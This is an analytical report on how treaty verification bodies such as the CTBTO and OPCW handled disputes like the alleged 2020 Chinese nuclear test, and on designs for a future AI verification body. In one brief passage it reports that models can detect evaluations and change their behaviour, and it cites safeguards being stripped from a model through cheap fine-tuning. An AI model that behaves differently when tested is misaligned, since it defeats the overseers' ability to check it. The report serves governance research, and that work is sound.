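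Provisional status also makes the organization's funding less secure. Resolution 2310 only urges states to support the CTBTO financially. From 2001, the George W. Bush administration declined to pay for preparing on-site inspections but kept paying for sensors whose data it wanted. A large contributor could thus choose which parts of the treaty to fund. In August 2026, SWP reported that the American contribution for the year was still pending.

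### From a sensor to a bulletin

Host states operate the monitoring stations. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how software detects seismic waves in the recordings. It compares the signal's strength over a short period with its average over a longer one, and flags the arrival of a wave when the ratio passes a threshold. Many stations are arrays of instruments whose recordings the software combines. Combining them partly cancels out random noise, so an array of 16 instruments can be up to four times as sensitive as a single one.

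Another program then looks for places and times that would explain the signals recorded at several stations, and compiles an automatic list of events. Analysts in Vienna correct the list and add events the program missed. About 60 percent of the entries in their final product, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, start from the automatic list. Signatories can receive the bulletins and the raw recordings, so a government that distrusts the analysts can redo the analysis itself.

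Sharing monitoring data makes a large explosion very hard to hide or invent. A host state might tamper with its own station, but it could not change what its neighbors' stations recorded. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

Osugi points out that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgment on what an event was to the member states, and that the treaty does not provide for calculating an explosion's size. The center can report when and where the ground shook and how strongly. That is most of what a government needs after a large explosion, but it falls far short after a small one.

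The bulletin also misses many small events. Kitov counted more than 5,000 entries from 2003 through 2025 for a wide area around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and estimated that the bulletin was complete there only down to about magnitude 4. The center normally requires signals from at least three main stations before it lists an event, so it usually leaves out a tremor that only one station records clearly.

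### The accusation and the two statements

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020 (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Just before making the accusation, he defended President Trump's October 2025 order to test American weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. China called the accusation a pretext for American tests. The timing makes that suspicion reasonable, but the US would have had the same reason to make the accusation if it were true.

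Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, replied the same day in a statement published by the CTBTO (2026) that the network could detect tests with yields of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. He said it had found no "event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" that day, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this.

Within days, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). Li left out the 500-tonne threshold, without which the statement seems to prove far more than it does.

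On February 17 another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan some 720 kilometers away had measured an explosion of magnitude 2.75 and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything else, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. The station, at Makanchi, belongs to the CTBTO's network. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that Yeaw also gave the time, 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time.

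Floyd then issued a new statement saying that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18 (CTBTO, 2026). They were far below the 500-tonne level, so their cause could not be assessed from these data alone.

Osugi finds it unclear why the organization mentioned the two events only then, and suspects some contact between it and the American government. A simpler reason may be that Yeaw had publicly said where to look. Kitov, who reprocessed three days of recordings without knowing the time, notes that the bulletin listed just one event in the region on June 22, at 10:38, so the two small events were not in the bulletin members had received.

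Strictly speaking, Floyd's two statements are compatible, since on February 6 he was answering reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes. But the wording was too strong, because analysts who cannot tell what caused a signal cannot say that it is inconsistent with a muffled test. The wording helped China for eleven days, though nothing suggests that China asked for it. An organization that leaves the verdict to its members still has to answer reporters, and its choice of words can favor one side.

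### What a magnitude of 2.75 could mean

Seismologists often estimate the yield of an explosion in hard rock with the formula m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm has base 10. A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tonnes. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, and American officials estimated 10 tonnes. By the same formula, a 500-tonne explosion has a magnitude of about 4.2, close to the level at which Kitov found the bulletin complete, and moves the ground about 30 times as much as one of magnitude 2.75.

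These figures apply only if nothing muffled the explosion. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, and that the largest reduction on record, in salt, was by a factor of 70.

| Apparent yield | Real yield if a cavity in hard rock muffled it | Real yield at the record reduction in salt |
|---|---|---|
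| 3 tonnes | 60–120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 200–400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 300–600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

SWP uses the middle row to argue that a nuclear explosion probably took place, because 200 to 400 tonnes is more than the experiments the treaty permits would release. This argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if somebody muffled the explosion in a cavity, and the main reason to think it was muffled is the belief that it was a secret nuclear test. The nuclear analyst Christopher Wright said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that, without a cavity, a few tonnes of ordinary explosive would be enough to explain the event.

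A muffled test was technically possible. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion requires a cavity about 20 meters in radius. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so 200 to 400 tonnes would require a radius of 12 to 15 meters. But Kitov adds that gas from the vaporized rock can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. Nobody has announced finding radioactive traces from June 2020.

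### One station and several readings

Explosions push rock outward and mainly produce compressional waves, while earthquakes make rock slide and usually produce stronger shear waves. NORSAR found strong compressional waves in the signal, which fits an explosion. According to Liang, it cautioned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and concluded that it could not confirm or refute the American claim. Norway is an American ally, so this caution is hard to attribute to politics.

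The location is just as uncertain. SWP places the source beneath the test site, but the coordinates in Floyd's statement are more than 100 kilometers from the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The coordinates also put the two events about 59 kilometers apart. SWP interprets the events as an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, which would have to happen in the same place. The coordinates would rule this out if they were exact, but they probably aren't, since NORSAR could not determine the location precisely either.

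Such vague coordinates would be a problem even if the treaty were in force. An inspection area may be no more than 50 kilometers across, so inspectors could not have covered both points in one visit.

Kitov's method, which searches for signals resembling those of known earlier events, found 30 small events in the region over the three days. Twenty of them occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which suggests mining and other industry. The signal at 9:18 came during those hours. Yeaw said the data did not fit a mining blast, but with so much blasting in the region, that claim needs a published analysis to support it.

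Other evidence has not helped much. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures taken on March 26 and June 25, 2020, of one group of tunnels and saw no significant change. They could not rule out a test in another part of the site, or one that left no mark on the surface. As of February 17, no other government had confirmed the accusation, according to the Polish analysis *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (PISM, 2026).

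The best case for the American claim rests on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, finds the claim "highly credible", partly because officials said they knew China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons, which they could not have learned from a seismometer. Ford helped prepare the State Department's 2020 report on Chinese compliance, which had a classified annex, so he may well know more than he can say. He has also argued for years that the United States should conduct small tests itself, and a Chinese violation would support that argument.

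Both governments could do more to settle the matter. The United States could release more of its evidence, although it may have sources to protect. China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to outsiders, and the Columbia University geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have the relevant recordings. If the signal came from an earthquake or a mine, China could greatly embarrass Washington by publishing them, with little harm to itself. Its failure to do so is mildly suspicious, but China keeps much else about Lop Nur secret, and it may not want to set a precedent of opening its records whenever a rival accuses it.

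The dispute had changed little by late 2026. On September 30 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to improve its ability to detect muffled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). On October 9 the Arms Control Association still described the data on the 2020 event as inconclusive. The treaty had gained one signature since February, for a total of 188, but was no closer to entering into force. In September the association had said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though the association believed the White House was still exploring its options.

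### Why the suspicion of 1997 collapsed

Open data had settled a similar dispute in the treaty's first year. On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site, and by the end of the month newspapers were reporting that officials in Washington suspected a nuclear test.

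Seismologists outside government could check this because stations in Scandinavia and Russia, some of them part of a prototype of the CTBTO's network, made their recordings available. The recordings put the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site. Richards and his Columbia colleague Won-Young Kim compared the waves that reached a station in northern Finland with those from earlier Soviet tests, and argued in *Nature* that October that the event was an earthquake. Norwegian analysts also found that a weaker event, which looked like an aftershock, had followed about four hours later. In November, after consulting outside experts, the CIA conceded that the event almost certainly had no connection to the test site and was not nuclear.

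The signal in 1997 was almost six times as strong as the one in 2020, and several stations recorded it well enough to locate the event. It had occurred in the sea, which ended a suspicion that rested partly on its location. In 2020 only one station recorded the event well, so each side could choose the explanation it preferred.

Politics also made it easier for the United States to drop its suspicion of Russia in 1997. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate that September and wanted it ratified, so a Russian violation would have been very inconvenient for him. The Trump administration, by contrast, was defending an order to resume testing when it accused China. Open data might have refuted a false claim in either case, but in 1997 the US government also stood to gain from backing down.

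### The stations that went silent in 2019

Sharing data helps only if the states that host the monitoring stations send the data. On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian navy missile range at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear specialists and released radioactivity. Seismic and infrasound stations in the CTBTO's network recorded it. Then some of Russia's radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, stopped transmitting. Dubna and Kirov stopped on August 10, and Bilibino and Zalesovo on August 13.

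The operators told the CTBTO that they had communication and network problems. A shared fault could stop several stations from sending data at once, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if this happened just when data on the air near the accident became important. On August 20 the organization said that Bilibino and Zalesovo were working again and sending the missing data. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the accident was outside the CTBTO's mandate and that sending data was voluntary.

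Ryabkov had a point about the mandate, because the explosion was not a nuclear weapon test. Russia may have been trying to keep the nature of the device secret rather than hide a violation of the test ban. DiNanno, then a more junior official, told a UN committee that October that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. But air filters have to be analyzed before they can be used to distinguish a reactor accident from a weapon test. If a state may switch off its stations whenever it considers an event outside the organization's mandate, it can also do so after a test.

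Other members could see that the stations had stopped, whereas nobody could see the United States withholding its photographs of the Syrian reactor. This visibility is a real advantage of the design. Norway also detected a little radioactive iodine near the Russian border in the days after the accident, though its authorities could not say where it came from. But the CTBTO could impose no penalty and could do little except ask the operators what was wrong.

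Washington has accused China of this as well as Russia. The State Department's 2020 report, which Ford quotes, said that China had frequently blocked data from its stations in the CTBTO's network. More recordings from inside China might have helped to locate the event of June 2020. The United States is China's main accuser, but the data center's logs would confirm or refute the claim, and the organization could routinely publish them for every station.

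### What members still argue about

Floyd, the CTBTO's head, did not endorse the American claim, although the United States had not paid its dues for the year. His statement of February 17 conceded only what the recordings showed. If the steering view were right, he would have been expected to give way to such a large contributor. He was probably better placed to resist than the heads of the IAEA and the OPCW, because his job did not require him to say whether China was guilty.

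The treaty leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. A small state can download the same recordings as the United States, but it has no spy satellites and often few seismologists to interpret them. This hardly matters for large explosions, which are obvious to everyone, but when an explosion is small, the states with the best intelligence can make accusations that others cannot check.

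Better sensors would narrow the range of events that governments can argue about. According to a 2020 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that Liang cites, the network may be able to detect explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites by comparing signals with old recordings. But detecting a small explosion does not show that it was nuclear. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the treaty never defines a nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association says that the five recognized nuclear powers all understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. Even if they do, a very small chain reaction inside a tunnel may leave no trace that distant sensors can detect.

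Checking an accusation of cheating would require a visit to the test site. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their permitted experiments, which would not require the treaty to be in force. The Biden administration also invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined, according to SWP. Their refusal doesn't show that either was cheating. A visit now could hardly settle what happened in 2020, but it could make the next accusation easier to check, provided the host did not choose which tunnel the visitors saw.

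## What an AI verification body would check, and who would control it

The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO each have a treaty that states what members may not do. As of December 2026, AI has neither a comparable treaty nor a verification body, though some of its developers are asking for limits. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a slower pace. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before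 each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Governments have been less enthusiastic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support in 2023 for an AI agency similar to the IAEA, according to the early draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), but his term ends this month.

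The closest thing to AI inspectors is Anthropic's promise, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how much AI research is done by AI. But Anthropic would be admitting them voluntarily, and no treaty would stop it from ending their access.

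### Chips, data centers, training runs and models

The most detailed limits come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in a full draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the process that adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

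Owners would also have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about four years to reach the banned level but only two weeks to reach the level that requires approval. It would therefore be hard to break the ban using unmonitored chips, but compliance with the approval rule would depend partly on honesty.

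Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspectors' job into four questions. Did a company produce its declared models in the way it claims? Do those models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test? Do the declared uses account for all the computing at known data centers? Does anyone have hidden data centers? A cheater would target the weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification to answer these questions.

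| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they do | Inspectors may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters show how hard the chips are working, and a trusted computer repeats samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
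| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the results |

The sensors have to be very accurate. Suppose power readings indicate that 100,000 H100s were busy for three months, but the declared work accounts for only 98,000. Running at half their peak speed, the other 2,000 could have performed almost eight times as many operations as the draft treaty allows in one run. A 2 percent measurement error would be enough to hide that.

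Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three hardware layers until researchers solve many problems, whereas the three layers that rely on people need little preparation. If each layer had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, all six together would catch it 88 percent of the time. The three human layers alone would catch it 66 percent of the time, or 51 percent without national intelligence. An early verification body would therefore rely heavily on evidence that powerful members can most easily select or withhold.

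### Three ways to divide the power

Baker and colleagues leave open which organization should do this work. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new treaty organization with its own inspectors, modeled on the OPCW but with a monitoring network like the CTBTO's. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with voluntary reports. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and other facilities after an anomaly or at a member's request. The proposal does not specify a board or a voting rule.

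A treaty organization of this kind could withhold its findings from its own member states. *Article IV* of an earlier draft treaty linked to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international agency pause a worrying training run, but the agency would share information about declared runs only if it found a violation. *Article IX* would also put the agency's own auditors inside high-risk organizations.

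The draft by Scher and colleagues also has a technical body and a Director-General, but it comes much closer to having states inspect each other. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve, in writing and on site, every run between the two thresholds, and either could refuse or demand changes. The rule applies to all members, so a French or Indian laboratory would need permission from both governments. The technical body would share information about declared runs with the two governments to support their own verification.

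An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Since the Council must approve challenge inspections, either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. At the OPCW, blocking a challenge inspection takes 31 of 41 votes. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council may also act as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes over violations, but it is hard to see how it could be neutral if one of its two members had accused the other.

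The Council could recall the Director-General, though neither country could do so alone. Either country could refuse the Director-General a second term. Council members would pay the whole regular budget, and if the two countries split it evenly, either could halve it by not paying. The United States was paying less than a quarter of the OPCW's budget when it forced Bustani out.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic because no agreement would work without these two countries, and each will want to check the other for itself. Mutual inspection also has a precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how, under a 1987 treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But no third country needed those inspectors' permission to run its own factories.

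Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that an international agency grow out of cooperation among the national institutes that test AI models for safety, beginning with tests of leading models and later trying out inspections of data centers. The network of institutes included the United States, Britain, Japan and several other allies, but not China. Until such an agency exists, each government decides what its own institute tests, so other members cannot outvote a powerful one, and countries without a capable institute must rely on other countries' results.

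| Design | Board | Voting rule | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organization (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | Left open | Left open | Its own monitoring network and inspectors |
| Mutual inspection (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China at first | Consensus, with vetoes | American and Chinese inspectors, the technical body, national intelligence |
| Network of institutes (Belfield's starting point) | No joint board that can overrule a government | No binding vote | National institutes' tests |

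Belfield would let only countries with certified AI regulation import the most advanced chips. This would give countries a strong incentive to comply, but it would also give the countries that make the chips a strong means of pressure. He also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together, which would put them in competition with countries whose access to chips depended on certification.

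Designers have paid less attention to voting rules than the disputes over Iran and Syria warrant. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new institutions, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question.

### What 99 past inspection arrangements suggest

Past treaties offer some evidence about which of these designs governments accept. The Uppsala database behind the 128-agreement study contains 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. Chennery and colleagues found that the parties used their own inspectors in 95 percent of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. In the 38 multilateral mechanisms, states inspected each other in 53 percent, a body created by the treaty inspected them in 26 percent, and an existing organization did in 21 percent. If the United States and China made a bilateral AI deal, precedent suggests that they would inspect each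 other.

Challenge verifications make up 9 of the 21 mechanisms that institutional bodies run (43 percent), but only 4 of the 78 in which the parties inspect each other (5 percent). Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That may be true, but Russia, Syria and Iran have dismissed many such findings.

Thirteen cases are too few to support a precise figure. If they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the institutions' share would run from 39 to 91 percent, but they are not, and mechanisms in the same treaty are hardly independent of each other. If the coders had classified two cases differently, the institutions' share would fall to 7 of 13. The two teams also give different totals for the treaties in the same data, 31 and 33.

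It also matters whether anyone uses these powers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that formal challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the violator had a great power as a patron. In an AI treaty, the most likely violators might be great powers themselves.

### Why steering could be easier than with weapons

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data that put about three quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item on the nuclear export-control list, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies.

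This concentration helps inspectors, who have fewer factories and data centers to watch. It also means the states under inspection would supply much of the equipment. A country whose companies design the chips would know the weaknesses of any monitoring feature inside them better than the inspectors would.

Experts are scarce too. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A body that could not match those salaries might have to borrow staff from companies or governments, as UNSCOM did in Iraq.

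*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA and OPCW depend on great powers for enforcement, so Russia could shield Syria. An AI verification body would often have to ask the United States or China to enforce a finding against that same country.

Inspectors would also have to rely much more on judgment. A laboratory can identify sarin, which has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous and test models for them. Rost (2026) warns in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behavior, and that full access to their internals does not solve the problem. If a test finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or it may have detected the test. As in nuclear inspections, the secretariat would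 have leeway in wording such a result, and governments would lobby over the wording.

A model may also be changed after it passes inspection, so inspectors could not assume that their approval still applied days later. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, using ten training examples at a cost of less than 20 cents.

The limits would need constant revision, whereas the IAEA does not have to renegotiate every year how much plutonium makes a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ operations would take about 10²², the level below which their draft requires no approval. The Director-General could tighten the thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after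 thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

### The dispute over perplexity

Counting operations misses these efficiency gains, so in November 2026 Pachocki proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) notes that the proposal came soon after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many in the industry.

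A model first learns to predict the next token, usually a word or part of one, in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

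Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. He admitted that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

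Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers and teaches models to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Loss is also easy to game.

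Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress perplexity misses. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52 percent of the pace of the best such models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If this also held for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov is not certain of, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

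A company that wanted its model to look less advanced might easily game the measure by using larger tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,600, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000. The first has a loss of 2.0 per token and a perplexity of 7.4, while the second has a loss of 2.6 and a perplexity of 13.5. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but members would still have to agree on the passage, including how much of it should be in English, Chinese or computer code.

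The choice of measure also determines who has to slow down. If two countries have equally capable models, one because of better text prediction and the other because of more reinforcement learning, a limit on loss could stop the first and let the second continue. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic took its position to hurt the other, and Kaplan offered to work on shared measures. But governments negotiating for their own companies would know which measure favored them. They could influence the body in their favor before it had inspected anything, and defend their choice with credible technical arguments.

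### What could make steering harder

Once members agree on a measure, machines can do much of the measuring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual patterns of computing to trigger challenge inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. Political pressure is also less likely to change a power meter's reading than a Director-General's judgment. If several members receive the readings at the same time, as they do with the CTBTO's recordings, no member can quietly suppress one.

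Automated checks could also protect secrets. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would confirm what chips were doing without revealing a company's models or data to inspectors. This would weaken the objection that inspectors are spies, which was partly justified in Iraq. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and much of it does not exist yet.

Some useful evidence can be collected without any government's consent. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviewed 24 of the IAEA's tools and rated a database of public information as one of the easiest to copy. Independent researchers could collect company announcements, patents and chip shipping records, much as IAEA analysts collect nuclear news. The paper rated mandatory inventories of data-center hardware as much less feasible for now, because they require a central body with the power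 to demand them.

Automated monitoring would still leave decisions to people. If sensors checked 1,000 data centers every day and gave a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, inspectors would face about 365 false alarms a year. They would have to decide which alarms to investigate first, and member states could pressure them over those decisions.

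## Which rules could keep an AI verification body from being steered

Rules can force a government to win over more people or act openly if it wants to pressure inspectors, but they cannot stop it from trying. The cases at the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO suggest rules for an AI verification body's head, funding, mandate, evidence and voting. Most of these rules would have helped in those cases, though governments would often have shifted their pressure elsewhere.

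### One term for the head, and a hearing before dismissal

The treaty could give the verification body's head a single seven-year term and list the grounds for dismissal, such as fraud or taking instructions from a government. A government that wanted to remove the head would have to put its charges in writing. A panel of judges, drawn by lot from a standing list, would hear both sides, and member states could vote on dismissal only if the panel upheld a charge.

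The Administrative Tribunal that ruled on Bustani's dismissal from the OPCW demanded something similar, but only after a successor had taken over. If the hearing had come first, the United States would have had to prove misconduct, not just complain about morale or management style. A one-term limit would also have spared the members from deciding in 2000 whether to keep Bustani. The OPCW told the tribunal that some of them already had doubts about him and renewed his term only because there was no other candidate and they hoped he would improve.

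A head who cannot serve a second term has less reason to please large member states, but may still want another job. Grossi's campaign for UN Secretary-General suggests that the treaty should also bar the head from running for other international posts while in office.

This much protection could leave members stuck with a bad manager for seven years. They could limit the damage by putting a separate administrator in charge of money and staffing, and they could replace that administrator by an ordinary vote. Most of the American charges against Bustani concerned money and staffing, so replacing an administrator would have dealt with them without removing the person responsible for findings.

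Governments can also exploit vacancies. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes, lost all its judges as their terms expired and no one replaced them. Members choose the judges by consensus, and the United States has blocked the selection process since 2017, according to *From Confrontation To Coexistence*. The European Union dates the loss of binding appeals to December 11, 2019, in *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). The Office of the United States Trade Representative still had "fundamental concerns" about the system in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), and Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the blockade has continued. An AI treaty would need a rule for such deadlocks. For instance, a departing official's deputy could take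 over for a year, after which members would draw lots among the candidates with majority support.

### Smaller shares and a reserve

The UN scale, which the OPCW adjusts for its own membership, limits the largest contributor to 22 percent. The United States paid that share in 2002, and it was large enough for a threat to withhold it to frighten the other members. A cap of 10 percent would weaken such threats but raise other members' dues. If two members pay 22 and 20 percent and the treaty caps both at 10, the rest must pay 80 percent of the budget instead of 58, an increase of more than a third. Basing dues on computing power would give the United States more leverage, because it has most of the world's AI computing capacity and would pay most of the budget.

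A reserve equal to the largest member's annual dues would give the secretariat a year to find other money. The OPCW would have needed about €13 million in 2002. It had to return late dues to members, €3.6 million for 2001 alone, and could have filled the reserve in about four years by keeping them. Governments that feared for the organization's survival could then have kept Bustani at least until the next budget. In 2026, a reserve of €21 million would have covered the OPCW's shortfall and avoided the pause in December.

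Members could also lose their votes once they owed six months' dues, instead of two years' dues as at the OPCW. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the Conference to make an exception for a member that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control, and an AI treaty could do the same for poor countries. These rules would work better against a government that uses money as a threat than against one that has lost interest. A government that is ready to leave will not care much about its vote, and a reserve runs out if the money never returns.

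### A written power to name violators

If the Chemical Weapons Convention had required the OPCW's Secretariat to name those responsible for chemical attacks, member states would not have needed to vote in June 2018 to give it that task. Russia could still have ended the joint investigation with the UN, but the Secretariat could have continued alone. It would also have had the same duty in Sudan and Ukraine as in Syria. The requirement would not have prevented Syria from keeping investigators out of Douma.

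Members of an AI treaty would also have to agree on who counts as the violator. A company from one country may train a model in a data center that a company from a second country owns in a third. The treaty could make the state hosting the chips responsible for stopping the training run, and the home state of the company training the model responsible for punishing it. Without such a rule, the governments could blame each other, and the secretariat would look political whichever one it named.

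A power to name anyone who exceeds a limit is of little use if the limit is out of date. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk. Officials may change the number, but the law gives no formula for doing so. With a formula, members could not freeze the limit by failing to agree. They would first have to agree on the formula, however, and experts disagree even on whether the limit should rise or fall. Some want the European threshold ten times higher, while the efficiency gains that Scher and colleagues describe are a reason to lower it.

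Governments may also refuse to sign a treaty that includes such a power. India and South Africa voted against attribution in 2018, and neither was simply protecting Syria. The chemical weapons treaty might have had fewer members if it had included attribution from the start.

### Inquiries that need no accuser

After the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. No member has ever requested one, partly because a request is a formal accusation against another government. The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would remove this obstacle.

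The procedure could borrow from existing treaties. If a data center used far more power than its declared work required, the secretariat would send the host government a standard question. The test-ban treaty gives a state 48 hours to explain an ambiguous event, according to the Arms Control Association, while Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. If the answer did not resolve the matter, inspectors would visit the data center unless three quarters of the board voted to stop them, the same rule the OPCW uses for challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 12 hours for that vote and excludes the accuser and the accused from it.

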